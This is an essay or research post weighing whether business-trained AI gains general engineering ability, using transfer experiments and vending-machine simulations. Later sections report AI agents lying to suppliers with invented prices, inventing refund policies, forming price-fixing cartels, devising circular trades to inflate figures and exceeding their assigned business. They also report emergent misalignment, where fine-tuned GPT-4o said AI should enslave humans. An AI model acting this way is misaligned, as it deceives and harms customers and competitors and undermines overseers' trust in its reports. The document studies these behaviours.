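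Yudkowsky considered whether an AI could design molecular machines without general ability, using specialised abilities as a beaver does to build dams. He thought this was possible but not what developers would get by default. He noted that animals never evolved to mine iron ore and smelt it into claws, although iron claws would presumably help them. But he admitted that what animals can't do is a poor guide, since no animal plays chess and AIs do. Ngo added that some things, such as spinning wheels, are easy for engineers but very hard for evolution, and that humans could fill in the gaps for a less general AI. If they are right, a specialised AI might contribute a lot to fusion, but its makers would still have to specialise it in fusion.

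### Whether generality arrives all at once

Some people who share Yudkowsky's outlook think that general intelligence is something a system either has or lacks. They compare it with Turing completeness. A computer is Turing complete if it can run any program, given enough time and memory, and a machine that falls just short can't do this at all. They argue that humans can likewise model anything that can be modelled, while a less general mind has only a set of specialized skills. On this view, a business AI below the threshold would be no use for physics, but one just above it could in principle learn physics as well as it could learn any other subject.

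Comparing general intelligence to Turing completeness can also weaken the case, because Turing completeness is very easy to achieve, even for a computer with only one type of instruction. A computer that can run any program still needs the right program, and if general intelligence is similar, some quite unimpressive networks may already have passed the threshold. Doubters also say that language and art, like chess, turned out not to require general intelligence. Shah expects the shallow rules that AI systems learn to deepen gradually, and suspects that Yudkowsky expects a sharper change.

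A geometric series shows how gradual improvement could still look like a threshold. Suppose that each good idea a system has leads on average to *r* more good ideas. If it starts with one, the total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

as long as *r* is less than 1. That comes to 2 ideas when *r* is 0.5 and to 10 when it is 0.9, and at 1 there is no limit. A steady rise in *r* would go almost unnoticed for a long time and then change everything. I find this more plausible than a strict yes-or-no property, though nobody has measured *r* for a business AI.

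Whatever *r* is, the system must be able to tell which of its ideas are good. In chess, it can play out the game and see who wins. In formal mathematics, it can use a proof checker to confirm every step. These reliable external checks let a system improve for a long time without new data from humans. Military strategy, law and business have no such check. Market results eventually provide some evidence of whether a business idea worked, but they come late and are hard to interpret. If lemonade sales double after a price cut, the cause might be the lower price or a heatwave.

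Human mathematicians managed for centuries without proof checkers, because they could usually tell when an idea made sense, and they got better at this with practice. An AI system would first have to acquire the same kind of judgement, but it could then make progress in business or physics with much less outside help.

The comparison between business and mathematics is less favourable to the business AI than it first looked, because business lacks a reliable judge. Running a company may well require more general ability than proving theorems, but it is a much worse way to learn, since the AI finds out slowly and unreliably whether it was right.

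### How broad a profit goal is

"Maximise profit" can describe the goal of almost any commercial AI, so we can infer very little from it about what the AI has to be able to do.

For a system that only sets tomorrow's prices for a shop, the equivalent of a blue car is another shop's prices, or perhaps hotel room rates. The red-car argument gives a good reason to expect the system to handle those with a little extra training, but it doesn't extend to reactors.

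A system that runs a supermarket chain has to negotiate with suppliers, choose sites, plan for strikes and keep thousands of fridges cold. It would need to understand people fairly well, and it might pick up some practical knowledge about energy, for example that fridges with doors use less of it. Its skills should carry over to other chains and probably to running warehouses. They might also carry over to managing a fusion company's budget, which is part of getting a reactor built, though most people wouldn't call it engineering.

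Now suppose that the system runs a car manufacturer for thirty years. Its first products won't stay profitable that long, so it has to keep developing new ones. If it designs engines, tests alloys and lays out factories itself, then engineering is part of its training domain, and the red-car argument becomes more convincing. A system that has gone from petrol engines to electric motors and then to batteries has practised learning new kinds of engineering. I expect it would learn about superconducting magnets much faster than the supermarket system would.

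But then the ability comes from thirty years of varied engineering work. If the car company judged the system on safety or on the number of cars sold instead, the system would presumably learn much the same engineering. And if it leaves the design work to human engineers, it may only learn how to choose good ones and when to believe them. Those skills are valuable in a chief executive, but many people succeed in that job without being able to design a gearbox.

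The long version of the goal would also be hard to train on directly. Training requires many attempts, and a thousand attempts at running a manufacturer for thirty years would take 30,000 years if made one after another. Developers would have to use old records, much shorter tasks or a simulated economy. The training might therefore cover only a small part of what a manufacturer could do in thirty years, even though the objective covers all of it.

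Fusion is far removed from the manufacturer's work, and even further from retail. A driver who switches from a red car to a blue one has nothing new to learn, but one who switches to a lorry has to learn about braking distances and wide turns, and one who switches to a helicopter has to learn new controls and a good deal of aerodynamics. Someone who moves from retail to fusion has to learn how plasmas become unstable, what neutrons do to steel and how to take measurements at over 100 million degrees, none of which resembles anything in a shop.

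Business and fusion research involve some of the same work. In a discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky said science would be harder than proving theorems partly because scientists have to come up with hypotheses about the real world and devise experiments to tell them apart. A supermarket that tries two prices in two similar towns does both on a small scale. A system that was good at this would have learned something useful for fusion research, even if it had only ever tested prices.

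But overlap isn't enough when the missing parts are essential. If a project has 20 parts and fails when any one of them fails, a system that gets each part right 99% of the time will complete the project about 82% of the time. If one part is unfamiliar and the system gets it right only one time in ten, the figure falls to about 8%. With five such parts, fewer than one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, even though the system is excellent at three quarters of the job. It would have to learn the unfamiliar parts first, which requires information and some way to practise.

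Shah used the car example against Yudkowsky himself. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI trained to behave well in safe situations might not do so in dangerous ones, because they would be so different. Shah replied that Yudkowsky wouldn't accept the same reasoning from someone who trained a robot only on blue cars and claimed this would make it bad at driving red ones. Yudkowsky answered that humans had generalised from the savannah to the vacuum of space, and that he expected abilities to carry over but not the willingness to accept correction. The car example can't settle which differences matter, because someone still has to judge whether a new situation differs only superficially, as a red car does from a blue one. Moving from business to fusion engineering is clearly more than a superficial change.

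One commenter on Soares's post compares this to matter and energy, which are the same thing at a deep level. Making a single gram of matter takes at least 25 million kilowatt-hours, so someone before the industrial revolution would have been wrong to predict that people who learned to harness enormous amounts of energy would soon be creating enormous amounts of matter. Retail and fusion may likewise require the same underlying ability to reason, but we can't infer from that how much more training it would take to get from one to the other.

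## Experiments on transfer between domains

To measure transfer, researchers test a model in several domains, train it further in one, and then repeat all the tests. The experiments mostly use mathematics, programming, puzzles and exam questions, because a program can mark the answers. None of them tests whether training a model to run a shop helps it design a fusion reactor. But if training on mathematics barely helps a model answer medical questions, it would be surprising if training it to sell groceries helped it with plasma physics.

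### Before and after

Nearly all of these experiments are on pretrained models like System B, so a good score after the extra training proves little by itself. Researchers therefore subtract the score that the same model got beforehand. If a domain has several tests, and test *t* has *N* questions, the average change is

Δ = Σ *N* × (accuracy after − accuracy before) / Σ *N*.

Suppose accuracy rises from 50% to 52% on a test with 900 questions and falls from 60% to 40% on one with 100. Then Δ is (900 × 2 − 100 × 20) / 1,000, or −0.2 percentage points. (A rise from 10% to 15% is 5 percentage points, although it is also a 50% improvement.)

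The gain in a model's score after further training can overstate what it learned, because the old score may understate what it could already do. A model that solves a problem but writes the answer in the wrong place gets no marks. If further training fixes that habit, its score rises even if it has learned nothing new about the subject. This happens often enough to affect how we should read most of the results below.

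### Mathematics and code

In the first of two studies, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 publicly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. They used 16 tests covering mathematics, code and knowledge-heavy subjects such as medicine, law and finance. On average, the models gained 2.87 points in the domains they had trained on and lost 3.19 points in the others.

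Mathematics and code looked like an exception. Models trained only on mathematics gained 2.18 percentage points of accuracy in mathematics and 4.77 in code, while those trained only on code gained 9.49 in code and 15.44 in mathematics. (The paper prints these differences as percentages.) Neither subject helped with the knowledge-heavy tests, where models trained on mathematics, code or both lost 0.27 points on average.

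Oddly, both groups improved more in the subject they hadn't studied. Hu and colleagues suggest that mathematics and code share a structured way of reasoning. Judging by the scores of individual models, much of the effect may have a more mundane explanation. Of the five models trained only on code, two gained 30.1 and 25.0 points in code, and the other three changed by +4.6, −1.9 and −6.3.

The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Absolute Zero Reasoner improved the most. Before reinforcement learning, they solved only 0.5% and 5.0% of a set of basic Python exercises, while a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family solved 67.3%. The larger models were probably failing to present their answers in the form that the marking program expected, since they were surely not that much worse at Python. The 7-billion model also went from 11.4% to 80.1% on school-level math word problems, and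 some of that rise probably came from fixing the same problem.

The second study by Hu and colleagues is more informative because they did the training themselves. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from a different domain: mathematics, code and knowledge-heavy questions. None of the three improved significantly on the other two domains taken together. The mathematics model gained 3.13 points in its own subject and lost 1.81 elsewhere, although it got slightly better at code. All three copies got worse at a test of financial problem-solving, including the one trained on knowledge-heavy questions, which fell from 52.0% to 41.4%.

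The same mathematics training improved a different model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, by 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 elsewhere. The gain elsewhere is small but statistically significant, so transfer outside the training domain isn't always zero or negative.

In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 10,000 mathematics problems. The training raised its average score on logic puzzles from 9.1% to 24.1% but lowered its average in coding from 67.5% to 60.6%. Of the two tests in the coding average, its score rose from 70.1% to 82.0% on one and fell from 64.8% to 39.2% on the other.

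Both tests ask for short Python programs, so the model is unlikely to have become both much better and much worse at programming. One difference is that the researchers included three worked examples in the prompt for the second test and none for the first. Li and colleagues also found that a mismatch between the prompt layouts used in training and testing can severely reduce a model's scores. Differences in prompt layout may therefore explain some of the disagreement about whether learning mathematics helps models write code.

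The largest models in these experiments come from *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), in which Tan, Geng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. The models improved on other mathematics tests, from school problems to competition questions. Their scores in code and science stayed almost flat at every size. On logic puzzles, some of the larger models got worse, particularly those with 14 billion parameters.

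So larger models didn't get more general benefit from mathematics training, at least up to 72 billion parameters. The leading systems of 2026 are much more capable than any of these models and might transfer skills better. The experiments give no strong reason to expect this, but they don't rule it out.

### Drawing out an ability or adding one

When training on one subject improves a model's performance on another, the model may have gained a new ability, or the training may just have elicited one it already had. Only a new ability could fill the gaps in what System B knows about fusion.

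In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) examined which subjects benefit from training on other subjects. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on one of six domains at a time, using 3,000 examples from each. The models improved at mathematics, code and science even when the training examples came from other domains. They improved little at logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation" (predicting what a piece of code will do without running it) unless they were trained directly on those tasks.

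Cheng and colleagues think this is because Qwen2.5 had already learned the relevant abilities from the large amount of mathematics, code and science in its pretraining data, so training on almost any reasoning task could bring them out. This remains a hypothesis because they didn't vary the pretraining, but other findings they cite support it. Researchers have improved Qwen models' performance in mathematics by giving random rewards, and even by rewarding wrong answers. Such rewards contain no information about how to do mathematics, so the ability must have come from somewhere else. These methods work much less well on some other families of models.

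In the same experiments, training in other domains raised scores most on the easier tests in mathematics and code, considerably less on competition problems, and hardly at all on the hardest tests. Designing a reactor is much harder than anything on these tests, so even the favourable results for science are little evidence that training in other domains would help with it.

A common way to tell elicitation from new ability is to let the model try many times. If it solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

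pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that solves a problem with probability *p* = 0.05 on each attempt has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises *p* to 0.6, the model becomes far more useful, but it could already find the solution. If *p* was zero before training, no number of attempts would have been enough, and a later success would be evidence of a new ability.

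Cheng and colleagues used this test on a hard mathematics competition. Their trained 7-billion-parameter model did better than the original when each had only a few attempts, but the original caught up at 64, which looks like elicitation. The trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead however many attempts each had. Both trained models also stayed ahead on Zebra puzzles, which involve using clues to work out details such as who lives in which house. Cheng and colleagues see this as a sign of new skill, since such puzzles are probably rarer in pretraining data.

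Li and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about the Zebra puzzles. Before they trained it, Qwen2.5-7B solved 0.3% of a similar set, but a version that had learned to follow instructions solved 31.5% without any puzzle training from them. The first score was therefore low mostly because the model didn't answer in the right form. A model that gets the form wrong every time will fail however many attempts it gets, so a low pass@*k* can wrongly suggest that it can't solve the puzzles.

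Puzzles about who is lying are a better example of direct training making a large difference. The instruction-following version of the model initially scored 10.1%. Mathematics training raised its score to 25.0%, and training on the puzzles raised it to 99.1%. The model may already have been able to solve a few more of the puzzles before this training, but nobody got its score close to 99% by training it on something else.

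What reinforcement learning can achieve also depends on the variety of things a model already tries, because a model that almost always does the same thing learns very little from being rewarded for it. RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) show this with an approximation in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*. If the model already gave a token in a successful attempt a probability of 1 − *ε*, training raises that probability by an amount proportional to *ε*². If it split its probability evenly between *N* tokens, the change is proportional to (1/*N*)(1 − 1/*N*). With *ε* = 0.01 the first factor is 0.0001, and with *N* = 4 the second is about 0.19, nearly 1,900 times as large.

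RRV and colleagues then had a small Llama model write up to 64 different correct solutions to each of about 7,000 school mathematics questions, and trained the model on these solutions before reinforcement learning. On hard competition problems from AIME 2024, its chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts was 5.7 points higher than with reinforcement learning alone. Its scores also improved on code and on reasoning about stories. The model wrote all the solutions itself, so new ways of combining old knowledge can carry over between subjects without any new facts.

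Business training might help System B with physics in the same way, for example if planning a supply chain made it better at checking its work. (A model trained on simulated physics is different, because its training does contain some of the physics.)

### A narrow skill that needed broad data

The studies discussed so far started with broadly trained models. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) instead examines whether a network can learn a narrow skill from scratch using only examples of that skill. This is close to System A's situation.

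The researchers invented a task in which each input is a string of 68 zeros and ones. The first four are switches and the other 64 are data. Each switch has its own four data bits, which the researchers choose in advance and the network has to learn. When a single switch is on, the right answer is 1 if an odd number of its four bits are ones, and 0 otherwise. When all four switches are on, the same rule applies to all 16 bits together.

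There is an easy way to do the 16-bit task for a network that has learned the four small ones. Say the four groups contain 1, 3, 2 and 0 ones. The small answers are 1, 1, 0 and 0. These contain two ones, which is an even number, so the answer to the large task is 0. (The 16 bits contain six ones in total, which gives the same result.)

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of all five tasks and 40 on the 16-bit task alone. Of the networks trained on the mixture, 27 learned the 16-bit task within 2 billion examples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. None of the networks trained only on the 16-bit task learned it within 2 billion.

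The 16-bit task is so hard to learn directly because a network that has found 15 of the 16 bits still does no better than a coin toss, since the last bit can reverse the answer. The easy four-bit tasks are much smaller. There are 635,376 ways to choose four bits out of 64, compared with about 490 trillion ways to choose 16, although training doesn't try the choices one by one. Like the rewards for each correct step in the 12-step fusion example, the easy tasks let the network learn the hard task in pieces.

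Networks with two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) did better than those with one. This fits the idea that the first layer computes the four small answers and the second combines them. But 19 of 40 networks with one hidden layer also learned the large task from the mixture, so combining answers across layers can't fully explain why broad data helps.

This experiment shows that a narrow skill can depend on broader ones, but not that a narrow goal leads a system to develop them. The networks with only the narrow goal didn't develop the broader skills, and they failed. The successful networks had examples of the easier tasks because the researchers supplied them, and those tasks were exactly the components of the harder one. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect System A to teach itself physics. It does give a reason to expect companies to use System B, since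 a company that wants a system to be very good at business may have to train it on much more than business.

Michaud and colleagues point out that their task is contrived and that many real skills don't work like this. For example, developers can train a self-driving car without first giving it large amounts of text. Nobody knows how much of running a company resembles the 16-bit task.

They also tried the reverse, cutting a broad network down to a single skill. They trained networks on two unrelated families of these tasks, then removed the neurons that mattered least to one family and briefly retrained the networks on it. They could often still recover some of the unwanted skill, but the result varied a lot between networks, and in some the skill disappeared. They did better by first training the network on the wanted skill with a penalty that pushed whole groups of weights towards zero.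 After this they couldn't recover the unwanted skill at all.

In a small Llama language model, they tried to keep only the ability to predict Python code. After some retraining, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. The knowledge of Python was evidently not in one convenient place. (They didn't test what else the smaller models could still do.)

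Two skills can use the same neurons without one being any help in learning the other, so this result doesn't by itself support the red-car argument, which relies on different tasks having a lot in common. The two families in the experiment depended on different bits, and knowing one family's bits gives no clue to the other's. Shared neurons do make skills hard to separate, so a company that wants a business AI without System B's physics might find that physics difficult to remove.

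Michaud and colleagues leave open whether today's models are large collections of separate skills or run on something closer to a single general method. Their experiments with small networks don't decide this. If the models are collections of skills, developers should in principle be able to extract a strong specialist, but if they rely on one general method, a specialist as good as the full model may be hard to make.

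### Losing old skills

Training a model for business could also make its physics worse, because nothing in the new training protects an ability that it doesn't test.

The risk that training will weaken a model's other skills depends on the training method. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, compared models trained to imitate worked solutions with models trained by reinforcement learning. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and tested five skills separately: calculating, listing all possible cases, following a process step by step, recalling facts, and catching mistakes. Imitation tended to make a model much better at one or two of these skills and worse than before at others, especially listing cases and following processes. Reinforcement learning kept the skills more even. With either method, training on mathematics helped little with tasks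 that don't require much reasoning.

Bai and colleagues think the difference comes from what each method rewards, since both changed a similar share of the parameters. Imitation trains the model to reproduce the exact wording of somebody else's solution. Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts and rewards them only for being right, so it puts less pressure on the model to change its existing behaviour.

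Hu and colleagues included two finance models among their 18, the closest thing to business training in these experiments. The larger one, Fin-o1-14B, scored 65.9% on the financial problems, compared with 69.5% for the model its developers started from. Its score also fell from 82.5% to 68.3% on medical exam questions and from 94.5% to 59.8% on one of the Python tests. The smaller model also did worse than its starting model, both in finance and elsewhere.

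Answering finance questions is very different from running a company, and some of the lost marks may again be due to the form of the answers. Two models are also too few to establish a rule. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that a System B trained for business will keep all the physics it had, let alone gain more.

### When bad behaviour spreads

One well-known result seems to show that narrow training can have very broad effects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The model then sometimes gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. It did this about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o did not. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

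The fine-tuning changed the model's behavior in a much wider range of situations than the examples covered, but it changed the model's propensities rather than its capabilities. GPT-4o could already write a speech for a villain who wants to enslave humanity, and would probably have done so for anyone who said it was for a novel. After the fine-tuning, it produced such text without being asked.

Behaviour may spread between domains more easily than ability because it requires little new information. Acting as if it doesn't care about the user is a single change that a model can apply to cooking advice as well as code. Designing a reactor requires thousands of separate facts and skills, which a change in attitude does not supply.

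In a control experiment, the users in the training examples said they wanted insecure code for a security class. The fine-tuned model didn't become generally misaligned, although the code was the same. This also suggests that the broader misalignment depended on the apparent intention behind the code, not on any programming technique in it.

To show that a new ability had spread, researchers would have to find a task outside the training domain that the fine-tuned model could do and the original model couldn't, even with good prompts and many attempts. Speeches about enslavement don't meet this standard, but a correct reactor calculation might if the original model had failed at it under the same conditions.

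The spread of behaviour is still a serious problem for a company. If the company rewards System B for hiding fees from customers, the model might become more willing to deceive people about other things, including the results of a safety test at a fusion plant, even if it has become no better at fusion.

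## General models asked to run a business

The researchers who have put AI systems in charge of shops and vending machines used commercial language models and wrote instructions for them, rather than training models from scratch on sales records. These systems are therefore examples of System B. A company has good reason to start the same way, because a model trained only on the company's sales table would have to learn English before it could email a supplier.

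GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, ranks first in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine for a year. It got the goal of maximising profit from a few sentences of instructions after training, when it had already learned whatever physics it knows.

### What the models already know

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the best available at science, among other things, and reports a score of 98% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. These are the company's own claims, and a mathematics score doesn't measure ability in physics. A single research problem gives a better idea of what such models can do.

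OpenAI's *How Alex Lupsasca learned to trust AI for real physics* (2026) describes how Lupsasca, who studies black holes, tested an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro. He had recently found new symmetries (changes that turn any solution into another solution) in an equation for how a black hole responds to tides, the stretching caused by another body's gravity. These symmetries explain why a well-known tidal effect is zero for black holes, and Lupsasca had worked on them directly for months. He gave GPT-5 Pro the equation and very little guidance, and it returned the same symmetries after about 18 minutes.

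Lupsasca already had the answer, so the model rediscovered a result. He later joined OpenAI, and OpenAI's account describes several successes and no failures, so we can't use it to estimate how often the model gets such problems right. But even one such success is hard to explain unless the model, which nobody had asked to make money, had learned a lot of physics.

### Solving an equation and building a machine

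The equation in Lupsasca's problem gave the model everything it needed, and a physicist could check a proposed symmetry by substituting it in. Engineers often have to work out what the problem is first. They choose materials whose properties nobody has measured under the right conditions, and they discover problems when a change to one part ruins another or when something they built breaks.

OpenAI's examples of Astra's work include a circuit board and a car transmission. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, these were 3D models, which Astra made by operating a computer. Making them takes skill, but a transmission that looks right on a screen can still have gears that break under load.

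The same article reports that Astra was briefly the top-rated model on a robot-control benchmark, ahead of models built for robotics. So a general model can beat specialized models at a practical skill. But Astra has to pause for seconds at a time to plan its next movement, which is too slow for most robot tasks. One doctoral student in robotics called it "not very useful" for now, although its abilities had shocked people in the field.

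Engineering projects also take a long time, and a model that answers each question well may still lose track of one. Backlund and Petersson, who founded the AI safety company Andon Labs, set out to measure this in *Vending-Bench* (2025). They noted that language models had reached PhD level in many academic fields but hadn't had the economic impact one might expect. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had suggested that models lacked long-term coherence, the ability to keep working sensibly on something over a long period. Backlund and Petersson therefore chose a business in which every step is easy and the only hard part is keeping at it for a long time.

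### How the vending simulation works

In the original Vending-Bench, a model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate one machine with 12 slots. At each step, a program shows the model its instructions and the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, the model chooses a tool, and the program carries out the action. The model can search the web, send emails, check its stock and money, and keep notes. For physical jobs, such as filling the machine or collecting cash, it gives orders to a second AI agent that stands in for a human worker. Each action moves the clock forward five minutes to five hours.

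To get stock, the model has to find wholesalers and email them. Another language model writes their replies, using information about the real wholesalers. Goods arrive a few days after the model orders them.

The simulation uses a formula to calculate how much customers buy. Each product has a usual price, usual daily sales and a price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to price. Suppose a machine sells ten cans a day at $2, and every 1% rise in price cuts sales by 1.5%. At $2.40, which is 20% more, it sells seven. If each can costs $1 wholesale, the higher price lowers daily profit from $10 to $9.80. The simulation also adjusts sales for the weekday, month, weather and variety of products, adds random noise, and caps sales at what the machine holds.

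Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times, for up to 2,000 messages per run, and scored it on its final cash plus the wholesale value of unsold stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, while one person with no experience of the task scored $844 in a five-hour session. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 and no sales.

In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so it couldn't fill the machine. Despite having a good deal of book knowledge, it didn't wait for the delivery. It decided to close the business, and when the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it tried to contact the FBI. Breakdowns like this didn't clearly coincide with a model's memory filling up, so lack of memory probably wasn't the main cause.

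The second version of the test runs for a full simulated year and counts only the money in the bank at the end. It is also harder, because suppliers may quote outrageous prices or go out of business, deliveries may come late, and customers may demand refunds. A run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

The newest models do far better at this. Andon Labs reports averages of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra and $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, and says the best models keep working at a steady rate all year. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol made $14,428, Grok 4.7 made $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's result (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*).

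So it's no longer accurate to say that language models break down after a few weeks of running a simple business. But a high score is weak evidence of what else a model can do. Opus 5.5, for example, made less money than its predecessor, which is no reason to think it knows less physics.

Running this kind of business well may not require a general model. *AutoVend* (2026) tested five language-model agents on running a network of vending machines at different sites, and four did worse than a program that followed fixed rules for managing stock. The rules contain no knowledge of physics or people. If a handful of rules is enough, the pressure towards general ability that Yudkowsky described to Ngo must be weak here, because separate tricks are easier to learn than a general method.

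### Real shops

In 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic tried a similar business with real customers in Project Vend. Anthropic's model Claude, under the name Claudius, sold snacks, drinks and other goods to staff at the company's San Francisco headquarters. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, recounts that Claudius started well, finding suppliers for speciality drinks and adjusting its stock to what employees wanted. By the end of the month it had lost money. It repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. At one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

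Claude could surely have explained in an exam why a shop shouldn't sell things for less than it paid for them, but it didn't use that knowledge when a customer asked for a discount. Physics knowledge could go unused in the same way.

The *Wall Street Journal* then gave Claude $1,000 to run a kiosk in the newspaper's offices. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Claude ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. Reporters had manipulated it into giving away its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

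That store, Andon Market, is a much larger experiment. Observer reports that Andon Labs gave a Claude-based agent named Luna $100,000, a credit card, two human employees and a shop on a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. When a journalist visited in September 2026, the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. It is too early to judge a business with a three-year lease, but success in the simulation evidently doesn't guarantee that a real shop will do well.

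All these agents had a shop or a machine to run. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models instead think up their own businesses and try to make as much profit as they can in the real world. Fifteen businesses on the benchmark's page had made 12 sales between them and lost a total of $2,742. Their names include Same Day Funeral Programs and Translated by Tomorrow. A few, such as Nolan Drawing Office, may involve technical work, but nothing suggests that any of them is an energy company. This is evidence about what models choose to do, but they could have avoided fusion either because they can't engineer it or because it is a poor way to make a quick profit.

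### Skills that nobody taught for the job

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs to test how far models would go for profit. Their study, made public in April 2026, put 20 commercial models in charge of simulated vending machines for a year. Each started with $500 and a small stock of crisps and fizzy drinks. Some ran alone, and others competed with three rivals they could email. The instructions neither told the models to break rules nor forbade it.

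The Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes a "broad pattern" of misconduct by AI agents. They refused refunds by claiming defects were normal variation or by inventing company policies. Three of them formed a price-fixing cartel, which they named the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one member found another undercutting the agreed prices. Soltes said the best models could negotiate and calculate valuations like a top MBA student.

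Soltes and Jung also charged the agents for every token they used, so thinking cost money, and the agents began to think less. At first they weighed refund requests carefully, but later dismissed most of them, often without looking. A profit goal can therefore make a model use an ability less. If a company charged System B for its reasoning, months of speculative work on fusion would look like a waste of money long before any reactor earned back the cost.

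Andon Labs found similar behaviour in newer models. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number. In one case, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the resulting figures were its old distributor's prices. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six games in which it competed with other models. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times but always rejected it.

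*CoffeeBench* (2026) gives a more technical example, in which six agents run a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. Under pressure to meet performance targets, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades, in which companies sell to each other in a loop to raise their reported sales or profits. Whether the trades went ahead depended on which model ran the other company, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused them. A model has to understand how accounts record a sale to think of such a scheme.

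Astra is unlikely to have learned accounting from scratch in ninety days of trading coffee. It had almost certainly encountered accounting in pretraining, as the vending agents had encountered cartels and fake quotes, which are common in news reports, court cases and novels. The profit goal led the models to use these skills without anyone listing them in the instructions. This partly supports people who expect surprises from business AIs, because a company can't predict from the job description which of a general model's abilities a goal will bring out, but it doesn't show that the goal created any of those abilities.

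### Why the missing engineers prove little

The agents did learn while running the business. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked which drinks sold fastest and worked out that sales rose at weekends. Others learned which suppliers were cheap. But these are facts about one small business, and the models kept them only in their notes and recent messages. Their parameters didn't change, so the next run started with the same model.

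None of these accounts describes an agent learning a technical discipline it had lacked. The closest case is Claude Opus 5, which was assigned to run one vending machine but, according to Inc. Russia, began selling goods wholesale to its rivals and planned to install a second machine. This went beyond its assigned business but still involved only selling goods.

The Vending-Bench results aren't good evidence against the fusion story, because engineering wasn't a way to win. Even a brilliant engineer running the vending machine would spend the year negotiating drink prices. The agent pays a flat $2 a day whatever electricity costs, so free fusion power wouldn't save it any money. The sales formula doesn't account for a better machine, and a year is too short to develop a reactor.

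Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to update a probability on new evidence, shows how little the result should change anyone's mind. Take someone who thinks it equally likely that a profit goal would or would not lead a model to learn engineering where engineering pays. Suppose that if it would, there is still only a 1% chance of seeing this in a vending simulation, and that if it wouldn't, there is no chance. After a simulation with no engineering in it, the probability of the first view is

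(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.497.

It has fallen from 50% to 49.7%. More simulations of the same kind would hardly help, because they would share the same flaw.

### An experiment that would separate the two sides

A better test would change the model's parameters by training it in a business, and then measure its science and engineering. Researchers could take one general model, make four copies and give each the same amount of reinforcement learning:

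1. The first copy runs a simulated retail business, and its reward is profit.
2. The second runs the same business, but its reward is the number of satisfied customers.
3. The third solves logic puzzles.
4. The fourth runs a factory for profit. It can read engineering manuals, and a better cooling design lowers its power bill.

Every copy would take the same physics and engineering design tests before and after training, with problems that appeared in none of the four courses. The prompts should have the same layout each time, and each copy should get many attempts at each problem, to help distinguish a new ability from better elicitation of an existing one.

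People who think a model learns only what its training rewards or gives it information about should expect only the fourth copy to improve much at engineering. Those who think a demanding goal produces general ability should expect the first copy to improve as well. If the second copy improves just as much as the first, the gain comes from the variety of problems in the business, not the profit goal. The puzzle-solving copy is included because almost any training might make a model a little more careful.

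Suppose the original model solves 40% of the physics problems, the retail copy 46% and the puzzle copy 45%. The puzzle copy also gained five points, so only one point of the retail copy's six-point gain is specific to business, and even that might be luck. With 1,000 problems and independent results, the standard error of the difference between two such scores (a measure of how much it varies by chance) is about 2.2 points. The researchers would need more problems and several training runs of each kind to tell whether the difference is real.

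Yudkowsky and Soares care most about the ability to learn, which a test of existing knowledge could miss. So the researchers should also invent a kind of machine that can't have appeared in any model's pretraining data, give every copy the same manual for it, and measure how quickly each learns to design working parts. If the retail copy learned much faster than the puzzle copy, that would support the view that running a business builds general ability, and it would be more relevant to fusion than a slightly higher score on a physics exam.

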